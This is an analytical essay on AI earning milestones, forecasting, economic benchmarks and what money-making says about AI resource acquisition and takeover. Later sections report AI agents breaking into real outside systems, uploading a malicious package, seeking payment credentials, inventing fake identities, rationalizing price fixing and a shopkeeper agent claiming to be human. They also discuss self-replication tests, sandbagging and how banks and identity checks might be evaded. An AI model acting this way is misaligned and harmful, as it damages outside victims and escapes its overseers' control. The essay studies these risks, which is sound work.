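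The squaring rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is p, a forecaster who says f can expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when she says exactly what she believes. But this holds only on average over many questions. If two questions both resolve as no, someone who answers zero to everything gets a perfect score without knowing anything about AI.

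The forecast with the lower score isn't the better one either. The 15 percent forecast was made 16 months before the deadline, while the 11 percent forecast covered only two weeks, plus the possibility that somebody had already succeeded and not yet announced it. If an AI had an 11 percent chance of reaching the target in any given fortnight, the chance that one would do so within a year would be 95 percent, which hardly anyone can have believed.

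### Why did the price stay at 11 percent?

A trader who was sure of the answer had little reason to correct the price. Betting 100 mana on "no" at that price would gain about 12 mana, or slightly less because the bet itself moves the price, while Manifold's daily bonus for making a prediction reaches 25 mana. A 12 percent return in two weeks would be excellent in a real-money market, but mana is play money, and the gain is hardly worth the time it takes to read the rules.

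Doubt about how the creator will rule reduces the reward further. Suppose a trader is certain that no AI has earned the money but sees a 1 in 20 chance that the creator will say yes anyway. Her expected gain falls from 12 mana to about 7. If she puts that chance at 11 percent, her expected gain is zero, and the price is a fair forecast of the ruling. Traders had some reason for doubt because the creator had never settled how much human help an AI could hire.

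Real-money sites have a version of this problem too. On Polymarket, as Astral Codex Ten explains, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA can stake it to vote on how a question resolves, and voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. Each voter therefore has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to vote, which is usually for the true answer but may not be.

Few people were trading on either question. The $10,000 question had 52 traders and a total volume of 6,967 mana. The $1 million question had 11 traders and a volume of 389 mana, less than half the 1,000 mana a new user gets for free, so the 15 percent was little more than the opinion of a few hobbyists.

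### Amodei's one-person company

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a much bolder forecast in May 2025. A colleague asked him when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would exist, and he said 2026, according to daax-dev's *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), notes on a talk he gave a year later. He reportedly put the chance at 70 to 80 percent, but the source, xhack-net's *Dario's '$1B with one person' vision now has a real-world match*, is a blog post that relies on press coverage.

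A human still runs the company in this forecast, so it is about people using AI, not AI acting alone. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated the forecast on May 6, 2026. He said that two-person companies had already reached $1 billion and that one person had built something worth several hundred million dollars. He called the remaining seven months "an eternity on the exponential".

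Less than four weeks remain, and no company with a single employee has publicly reached the mark. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman's prediction has come through* (2026) counts Medvi, a seller of weight-loss drugs, as a success for Altman's similar prediction because its two workers are brothers. Strict resolution criteria would exclude a company with two workers. Altman had named no year. Fortune (2024) quotes him describing a betting pool among technology executives on when it would happen.

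In one of the better-documented solo successes, Maor Shlomo built the software company Base44 in four months and sold it for $80 million in June 2025, 8 percent of the $1 billion target (Nolan 2026, *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*). He sold partly because he needed help with marketing. Companies also reached very high values per employee before the current AI tools existed. In 2012 Facebook agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, which had about 13 employees, or about $77 million per employee. WhatsApp, which had 55 employees, sold two years later for as much as $345 million per employee.

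Amodei's forecast could still come true suddenly, because a valuation needs only one willing investor. If an investor pays $10 million for 1 percent of a one-person start-up, the company is worth $1 billion on paper, whether or not it has sold anything. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) nevertheless put the chance at 6 percent in November 2025, with a deadline three years later than his.

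| Forecast | Probability | Deadline | Brier score if no | Brier score if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 from $100, Manifold | 11% | End of 2025 | 0.012 | 0.79 |
| $1 million, *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* | 15% | August 2026 | 0.023 | 0.72 |
| $1 million, Metaculus | 13% | End of 2029 | 0.017 | 0.76 |
| One-employee company, Metaculus | 6% | End of 2029 | 0.004 | 0.88 |
| One-employee company, Amodei | 70–80%, reportedly | End of 2026 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.04–0.09 |

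If the year ends without such a company, Amodei will do worse than someone who flipped a coin.

### Most other AI forecasts were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most groups had been too skeptical. Superforecasters, the people with the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

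Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, by about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

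Todd had given that a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027, so the forecast would get a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. That is 25 times the sum of the two Manifold scores. One unexpected event can outweigh the many good scores a forecaster gets by giving low probabilities to things that don't happen.

"Almost everyone" may be a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. For Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. The respondents had the easier task of forecasting only about a year ahead, but their two clear errors were still in the direction Todd describes.

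As a rough correction, Todd suggests that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months takes between six and 18. He doesn't apply this rule to longer periods, but doing so would move Suleyman's two years to between July 2025 and July 2029, and Amodei's date could slip to early 2030. If the milestone is reached by those dates, both forecasts might look like ordinary executive optimism.

### Why earning might lag behind

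Forecasters did well on one part of Todd's list. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. An earning milestone tests a single system, as a benchmark does, but the result also depends on how the economy responds, as effects on GDP and employment do.

Developers can run a benchmark on every new model, and they can practice for it. A trial with $100,000 takes months and may lose the money, so very few people have run one. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco is the clearest example of such a trial. Some of the delay in reaching the milestone may be because so few people have tried.

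AI companies' revenue is a poor guide to whether agents can run profitable businesses, because it comes from customers who pay for help with their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic could earn $100 billion a year even if no agent ran a profitable business. Whatever an agent-run business pays them also reduces its own profit. Polsia's founder lost money on many customers because of what he paid to use Claude, and later switched to free Chinese models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

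Competition may matter most, because improvements in other models make it harder to profit in a market but don't make a mathematics problem harder to solve. The same report describes Troy Johnston, who used AI to write an app that helps people get more out of their credit cards. He has no employees and makes about $3,000 a month. At that rate, he would need about 28 years to make $1 million. He worries that others can now copy such a business as easily as he built it.

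There are signs, though, that AI is helping people earn more. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) cites figures from the payment company Stripe showing that its median new business in 2026 was making 50 percent more revenue than the median new business in 2025 at the same stage. The number of one-person businesses on Stripe with more than $1 million in revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to 凤凰网科技. Much of that doubling happened before agents could do much unaided, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and a person chose what to sell in all these businesses.

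### What two answers can prove

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 percent of the events she gives a 10 percent chance happen. Two questions are too few to show whether Manifold's forecasts are well calibrated. If its 15 and 11 percent were right, there was a 76 percent chance that both questions would resolve no. If the real chances were twice as high, there was a 55 percent chance. If success was impossible, both were certain to resolve no, which makes the outcome only about 1.3 times as likely as it was at Manifold's prices.

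Discrediting such prices would take a long run of failures. If the questions were independent and each had a 13 percent chance of resolving yes, 22 in a row would have to resolve no before the chance of such a run fell below 5 percent. Questions about earning money aren't independent, since the same few models attempt all of them and meet the same obstacles with banks, advertising and customers. A model that overcame those obstacles could turn many of the answers to yes within months. AI scores on FrontierMath rose from 40 to 94 percent in about nine months.

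## What would a pass or a failure show about an AI's abilities?

A pass would show that an AI had done something very few competent business owners ever manage. A failure would show much less, because almost everyone fails. Neither result would show much about whether an AI could get money or computers against people's wishes, an ability that matters in many accounts of AI takeover.

### How hard is the target for people?

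Suleyman's essay doesn't estimate how many people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. A fair estimate would have to count everyone who put that much into a new online shop, including those who quietly closed it. An estimate based on press stories would be far too high, because successful sellers are much more likely to give interviews.

The pass rate is probably low even for good sellers. Suppose 10 percent of experienced sellers could turn $100,000 into $1 million within six months. If an investor gave 100 of them $100,000 each, the ten who passed would return the full $10 million. If the other 90 gave back half their money on average, the investor would have $14.5 million, a gain of 45 percent in half a year. That gain would be large enough to share with the sellers, so investors would keep funding such shops until weaker sellers and crowded markets brought the pass rate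 down.

Multiplying a stake by ten repeatedly is even harder than doing it once. Someone who started with $100,000 and did it every six months would have $10 million after a year, $1 billion after two years and $100 billion after three. No shopkeeper has a record like that, partly because an idea that works with $100,000 often doesn't work with $10 million.

Ordinary competence is enough to keep a shop open and perhaps earn a decent return, but not to produce tenfold growth in six months. An AI could therefore do the work of almost any shop manager for a fraction of the wage and still never pass.

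A failure is weak evidence that an AI lacks ability, because even an excellent seller can fail most of the time. Suppose an excellent seller passes 5 percent of the time and a hopeless one never does. Someone who thinks an AI is equally likely to be either should lower the chance that it is excellent from 50 to 49 percent after one failure. Ten independent failures in a row would lower it only to 37 percent.

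A low human success rate also makes a pass harder to interpret if the rules allow trading. A gambler making fair bets can pass up to 10 percent of the time, twice as often as the excellent seller in this example. A report that an AI had passed, with no further details, would then suggest gambling. Steady profits from several products would be good evidence that the AI could judge what strangers want, bargain with suppliers and keep a plan going for months. But that evidence would come from one line of business, and Suleyman's claims about elections and warfare would need separate evidence.

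### Why a first pass might not repeat

A person with a rare talent for selling can profit from it for decades because nobody can copy it. But anyone with access to an AI model can start another copy in minutes. If one copy finds a profitable product, others can find it too and will compete for the same customers.

The economist Augustin Cournot published a simple model of this kind of competition in 1838. Suppose n identical sellers offer the same product, each decides how much to sell, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If a lone seller would earn a profit of π₁, each of the n sellers earns

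πₙ = 4π₁ / (n + 1)²

The table applies this to a product that would earn a lone seller $1 million. The customers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

| Copies selling the product | Profit of each copy | Profit of all copies together | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $444,000 | $889,000 | $889,000 |
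| 5 | $111,000 | $556,000 | $1,389,000 |
| 10 | $33,000 | $331,000 | $1,653,000 |
| 100 | $392 | $39,000 | $1,961,000 |

One rival copy is enough to turn a pass into a failure. With 100 copies, each earns slightly less than the $400 of compute that an average agent used in Bottleneck Labs' three-day trial. The profit has nearly disappeared, even though every copy is as able as the lone seller was and customers are almost four times better off. So if a model passed once and its copies then failed for a year, the failures wouldn't show that the pass was a fluke.

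The argument depends on copies having the same ideas, and they often do. In the cryptocurrency trial DX Terminal Pro, nearly half the active agents bought the same token within an hour. Felix, Tally and the agent behind *Day 10* all chose to sell guides to running AI agents. Only Felix, whose owner already had an audience, is known to have sold many.

Competition doesn't remove every advantage, though. The first shop to sell a product collects reviews and regular customers, and it may sign an exclusive contract with the best supplier. Copies that start with different information may also choose different products. So if the argument is right, later attempts will earn less on average, but a second pass is still possible.

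Profit measures how far a seller is ahead of its rivals more than how capable it is. A developer that wanted a pass would have the best chance with an unreleased model, because competitors could use it too after release, so the first pass might happen in private.

### Hard proofs and unprofitable shops

AI's record in 2026 was very uneven. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no fast method can find an answer even slightly better than a standard technique gives. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving it for as long as he had known her. Eight weeks after the release, leading models opened 15 small businesses, all of which lost money.

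Anyone who had judged AI only by how well it ran shops would have badly underestimated its abilities. People could also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a system able to prove famous conjectures is sure to manage a small shop.

A failed attempt to turn $100,000 into $1 million can cost more than a failed attempt to prove a conjecture. A developer can run a model on a conjecture 1,000 times and keep the one good attempt, because a computer can check whether the proof is correct, and a correct proof counts even if the model found it by luck. Trying to reach $1 million 1,000 times would put $100 million at risk, and even then a single success might be the result of gambling.

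A seller also has to persuade people. Moshkovitz told her husband that the proof read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", and Aaronson reported a day after the release that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the new proofs. This didn't affect the check by Lean, a program that only tests whether each step of a proof follows, but a customer who finds a web page that confusing will leave. Feedback from customers is also slow and ambiguous. An agent that sells nothing can't easily tell whether the price, the product or the advertisement was at fault.

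A pass-or-fail result also leaves out most of what a trial shows. In Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, while Hearthwish made none and lost $273. Both count as failures, although Santa Picked Up had found something strangers would buy. Claude Fable 5.2 made sales in four of its five businesses, which is fairly good evidence that its first customers were not a fluke.

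An agent may also do much of the work well and still lose money. Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that agents were hiring staff, managing supply chains and passing government labor inspections. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is roughly right, agents can already do many of the separate tasks on Suleyman's list, and their main weaknesses are choosing what to sell and finding customers.

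Some failures come from unwillingness. GPT-6.2 Astra turned down steps that a bolder agent would have taken. A model could also, in principle, hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for sandbagging in more than 2,700 records of its past tests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though models could sandbag when told to. Sandbagging seems an unlikely explanation for the money models lost running shops, but it is a more serious concern in tests of dangerous abilities.

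Failures also go out of date quickly. The first version of Anthropic's office shopkeeper sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, but later versions did much better.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, attacks people who respond to each AI achievement by naming something else AI must do before they will worry. Twenty years ago, he writes, even skeptical computer scientists would have accepted AI agents breaking out of containment and solving the most famous mathematics problems as signs that it was time to panic. He thinks both have now happened and that many of the skeptics have just set new conditions.

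Suleyman's test is less open to this complaint than most, because he set the target in 2023 and it has, if anything, become easier since then. But waiting until an AI makes a million dollars would be a poor rule for deciding when to take AI seriously, because anyone who followed it would have missed AI's progress in mathematics.

### Testing whether an AI can acquire resources

Many accounts of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control against people's wishes, include a step where the systems obtain money or computing power that nobody meant them to have. An AI that depends on its developer's computers stops when the developer turns them off. With its own computing power, it could keep running and copy itself, and with money it could also pay people to do physical work.

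AISI tests for these abilities with RepliBench, a set of tasks covering four parts of self-replication: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping it running there. The tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

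The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later steps. A real attempt would need every step to work in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps worked 60 percent of the time and the AI got one try at each, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, it would complete them 66 percent of the time, so modest improvements at each step can greatly increase the overall success rate. A real AI could retry some steps, but each failed try might expose it.

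AISI warns that its tasks are simplified and that models of that period were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to. The scores are more than a year old and predate the agents in the 2026 business trials.

AISI's newer tests focus more on whether models break rules without being asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cybersecurity exercises in which another AI simulated the whole environment. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and it invented fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions to see what the model would attempt without them. The result is therefore better evidence of the model's tendencies than of the danger from the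 product customers use.

Developers' own safety rules give little weight to earning money. The "tracked" categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these for each major release and requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Acquiring resources falls under "autonomous replication and adaptation", one of the research categories, which OpenAI is still studying and which have no such thresholds. Running a profitable shop would fall far short of even that category's definition, which requires the AI to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

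OpenAI's reason is that its account of how autonomous replication would cause harm isn't mature enough yet. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other things, evaluators can measure it and the harm would be new and hard to undo. Small thefts by an AI might not qualify, since human criminals already steal and banks can reverse some payments. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed, especially for autonomous replication. The objection has some force, because an AI looking for ways around its restrictions might well find one that nobody had described.

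Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its thresholds around weapons, sabotage by AI systems with harmful aims, and automated research. One way to reach the research threshold is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times what those employees cost. A company that paid five times as much as its rivals for the same work would probably go bankrupt. So an AI could reach a level of ability that Anthropic considers dangerous while still being too expensive to run a profitable business.

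### Is honest earning a good proxy?

The conditions of Suleyman's test differ in several ways from those that an AI would face if it acted against people's wishes.

| | Suleyman's test | Acquiring resources against people's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account and signatures | A human provides them | The AI has to get past identity checks, use someone else's account or do without |
| Customers | They have to choose to pay | Theft doesn't need any |
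| Sum needed | $1 million | Enough to keep running |
| Attention | Harmless, and often good for sales | Could end the attempt |
| Other people's response | Rivals copy the product | Victims, companies and police try to stop it |

The bank account is the most important difference. A human provides it, so an AI could pass without facing the identity checks that might stop it from acting alone. An AI that failed because its candles didn't sell wouldn't have faced those checks either.

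An AI could also support itself while falling far short of the milestone, because the milestone requires much more money. At the rate in Bottleneck Labs' trial, an agent uses about $133 of compute a day, or about $24,000 in six months. Suleyman's test requires a profit of at least $900,000, more than 37 times as much.

Even a small surplus could pay for growth. Suppose each copy earns 10 percent more than the $133 it costs per day, and starting another copy costs $1,000. Each copy could then pay for a new one every 75 days, so one copy would become 16 after 300 days. But competition would limit this growth too. If all 16 copies sold the same thing, they would drive down the price, and a small drop would erase a 10 percent surplus. An AI that earns its money through honest sales would need a constant supply of new products, or a large market, to keep multiplying.

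A pass would probably still matter, because an AI that could reliably make $900,000 in six months would have little trouble finding a person willing to open a bank account in return for a share. Checks on the owner's identity can't easily establish who is telling the owner what to do. Strong earning ability would therefore make some of the controls easier to get around. Weak earning ability offers only limited reassurance, because an AI could obtain money in other ways.

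### Can banks and customers stop it?

The case for treating banks and customers as points of control is that an AI that needs millions of dollars also needs the continued cooperation of many people, who would withdraw it if they knew what was happening. Money in a bank is the bank's promise to pay, which the bank can refuse to honor by freezing the account. A card company can reverse a payment, and a cloud provider can shut down a server when the bill goes unpaid. A business also deals with customers, suppliers and tax officials, any of whom may notice something odd.

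The Bottleneck Labs trial gives this view some support, because email providers blocked Qwen and its invoices brought in nothing. But the company canceled those invoices itself, and if an AI were acting against its operator's wishes, the operator might not find the invoices in time. The trial shows that people can stop an agent they are watching, but it is weaker evidence about the payment system's own defenses.

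Those defenses may also be getting easier to get past. RepliBench's tasks include identity checks, and models were relatively good at its money tasks by 2025. AI systems are also gaining more legitimate access to financial services. AISI classified more than 1,000 public tools that provide this access and found that new ones increasingly let an AI carry out transactions as well as read data. Such tools usually leave a human or a company responsible for the account, but they make it more common for a bank to see an AI moving money.

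People who think controls of this kind are too weak reply that theft and fraud don't need anyone's informed consent, and that a thief doesn't have to design a product or find a buyer. An AI that breaks into a computer can use its processing power directly and may never need a bank account. It can also take cryptocurrency. No bank can freeze this while only the thief holds the keys, although exchanges can refuse to convert it into ordinary money.

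People already use AI for fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious use of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. People directed those operations, so they aren't evidence that an AI could run a scam by itself, but they do show that a dishonest AI might find human partners who have experience getting past banks.

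Anthropic could stop these users because they reached Claude through its service. So a developer can also control what an AI does, perhaps more than any bank can. The developer would lose much of that control if the AI copied its own weights to computers elsewhere, which is why evaluators test for that ability separately.

### Could danger come before honest profit?

The clearest evidence comes from four incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access, and they broke into real outside systems.

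In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy the number, failed to get the money, and then found a free email service. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used what it learned from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

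Mythos 5 tried and failed to pay for a phone number, a very small step in acquiring resources, yet it still did real damage. That attempt would not have looked alarming in a test of earning ability. This is fairly strong evidence that an AI can be dangerous without being able to obtain money, let alone earn it.

This behavior is much weaker evidence about takeover. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. None of them tried to build up money or computing power for later use. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings a simulation, and in reruns it stopped only when researchers gave it unmistakable proof that its surroundings were real. Another model stopped once it realized it was attacking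 real systems, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the case.

The setting was also unusual, because the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products and had instructions to attack something. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The incidents were rare mainly because the conditions for them were rare. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

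AISI also had an incident in July 2026. According to AISI, it ran one security exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, which is somewhat reassuring for people who rely on human control, but the agents had already taken 19 such actions by then.

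OpenAI's models show the same order of events. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the highest level of cyber risk for Astra, a model it was about to release. Under OpenAI's framework, that level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity when it began rolling the model out. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, opened five businesses at the end of November and made no sales.

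The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Astra lost sales by being cautious and had only three days to build a business. Being able to break into computers also doesn't mean an agent can keep what it takes. Even so, agents already have serious offensive ability but cannot yet reliably run a profitable business alone, so reaching an earning milestone was not an early sign of that ability.

The logs of a business trial may give more warning of problems than its bank balance. Anthropic cites Claude Fable 5 as an earlier example of biased reasoning. In a business simulation, the model described price fixing as unethical but then talked itself into doing it, which an auditor who read only the accounts would have missed.

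### Which results should change people's minds?

People who trust banks and identity checks to stop AI agents would have more reason to worry if an agent got past them in a realistic test. Banks and cloud companies could agree to let an agent try to open accounts and pay for its own computing power while their fraud teams looked for it. Running for 90 days at $133 a day would cost about $12,000. If agents regularly managed this without a human partner, the controls would be weaker than they seem. Higher scores on the later RepliBench steps would also be cause for concern, because keeping a copy running was among the hardest steps for models.

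People who think theft is enough should worry less if strong models, with their safeguards off, repeatedly break into test systems but can't keep what they gain. The models might lose access within hours, or fail to turn stolen credentials into money or lasting computing power. This would be most persuasive if it stayed true as the models got better at hacking. Another year of unprofitable AI-run shops shouldn't reassure these people, because their argument doesn't depend on AIs making an honest profit.

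An honest pass should change both groups' views somewhat, especially if the AI repeated it in different markets. It would show that an AI could get many strangers to cooperate over months and could afford to pay for help it couldn't get otherwise. The evidence would be stronger if the AI had itself dealt with the bank. If a model kept losing money running a shop but held on to stolen computing power for weeks, the earning milestone would have come too late to serve as a warning.

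## Would another economic test tell us more?

Another test would tell us more for most purposes. We can better measure how much useful work an AI can do by giving it specific jobs and comparing the results with a professional's. Such tests cover many more kinds of work than running one shop does, and luck affects them much less. But in all of them somebody else has already decided what is worth doing, and the AI never has to find anyone who will pay for it.

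### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects cost $143,991 in total, or about $600 each, and took an average of 28.9 hours. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. If a majority thinks a reasonable client would accept the AI's version, the project counts as automated.

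When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and by October Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent. The newest figure is 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes it from the comparison Anthropic published in November.

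If those 99 projects had the average price, clients would have paid about $59,000 for them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs the index with Scale Labs, let Fable 5 use up to $150 of compute per project. Under the same limit, Fable 5.2's 240 attempts would cost at most $36,000, leaving a profit of at least $23,000. In July, clients would have paid about $23,000 for Fable 5's work, less than the most it could have spent. These figures assume that 240 clients had already hired the AI and that the 141 who got unusable work would simply not pay.

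The RLI shows where an AI is weak, which profit can hide. An agent that can't draw can open a business that needs no drawings, but in the RLI it has to attempt them. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

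Profit has an advantage in grading, because customers judge the product themselves. The RLI needs paid experts, and the Center for AI Safety's attempt to replace them with an AI judge went badly. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and noticing this meant opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. (A customer might have missed it too, at least until the builders arrived.)

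### Professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year (*GDPval*, 2025). The tasks take an expert seven hours on average and include preparing a price quote for medical equipment and writing up an insurance investigation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the AI's work against a human professional's without knowing which is which.

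*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the top GDPval score in February 2026 as 74 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro's work won 60 percent of its comparisons with a professional's work and tied 14 percent, so experts preferred the model's work more than twice as often as the professional's. There may be little room left for improvement. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

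Each task comes with all the information it requires, and the AI delivers its work once, without asking questions or getting feedback, so a score of 74 percent doesn't mean that an AI can do 74 percent of these jobs. Brand and Burnham therefore expect AIs with high scores to change how people do their jobs, with more delegating and checking, rather than replace the jobs outright.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models gathered the context themselves, and the best scored 65 percent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, none of which met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

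GDPx, a newer set of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is much harder. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and software engineering. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields where the most capable models are worth their price. At the launch in early November, the best model scored 12 percent, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 16.4 percent.

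GDPx is useful for ranking the strongest models, but the 19.3 percent score is a poor measure of how much ordinary work they can do, because its makers wanted tasks that current models usually fail. The scores also depend on what a model is allowed to do. Safety filters block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, and Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those fields.

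### A judge who can set any task

Developers can train their models on the kinds of tasks in a published test. To prevent this, the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggests keeping the tasks secret. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he proposes giving an AI or a skilled professional a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. A judge then designs several days of work that neither has seen before. The judge might train them as call center operators, have them take calls, and give feedback as they go. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

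Ng's test would measure how well an AI learns a job and responds to correction, which the RLI and GDPval don't measure. Profit doesn't reliably measure this either, because an agent that starts with a good product can make a profit for years without learning anything new. But Ng has published no results, and he doesn't say how many tasks an AI has to pass. Passing a single task would prove little, because an AI that can do only half of the jobs a judge might choose has a 50 percent chance of passing. Its chance of passing ten in a row is 0.1 percent. Ten tasks would take weeks, though, and an AI that can do 90 percent of the jobs would still fail at least one about two times in three.

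### What only profit measures

In one RLI project, the client wanted a new engagement ring and already knew which stone it should have. A jeweler starting with $100,000 would have to guess which rings strangers want, choose a price, and get people to look at them. The RLI leaves this out by design. Scale Labs excluded projects that involve dealing directly with clients, as well as work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as getting a website to rank higher in search results.

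Three weeks after Anthropic published Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent on the RLI, all five of the model's businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench lost money, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which leads GDPx, sold nothing. The contest was very short, but no one would have predicted poor sales from either model's score on professional tasks.

It is less clear how much this missing ability matters. Most people who do valuable work never look for a customer, because their employer does it for them. An AI could replace a large part of an office's staff without being able to sell anything, so the RLI is the better guide for predicting effects on jobs. Selling is also partly a contest for attention, so some of what a good seller earns comes at the expense of other sellers. Profit matters more for predicting whether an AI could support itself without an employer.

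### A better earning test

A better test could keep the stake but drop the all-or-nothing target. In the version proposed here, ten copies of one agent each get $100,000 and two years, and may earn money only by selling goods or services. Humans may open accounts and sign documents but may not choose products. A run that breaks the conduct rules counts as a failure.

Ten experienced online sellers get the same stake and software as the agents. The organizers choose them at random from applicants who have no large following, and pay them a fixed wage so nobody has a reason to gamble. One agent and one person start each month, so each pair faces the same season.

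"The same software" has to include AI assistants for at least some of the sellers, since any real competitor could use one. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge University research center, seven researchers argue in *Science* that evaluators should ask both what an AI can do alone and whether working with it empowers people. Five of the ten sellers could use assistants while the other five work without them, although with groups this small only a very large difference would be convincing.

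The organizers also compare every business with an untouched account. At 4 percent interest, $100,000 earns $4,000 in a year, so a business that makes less than that was not worth running.

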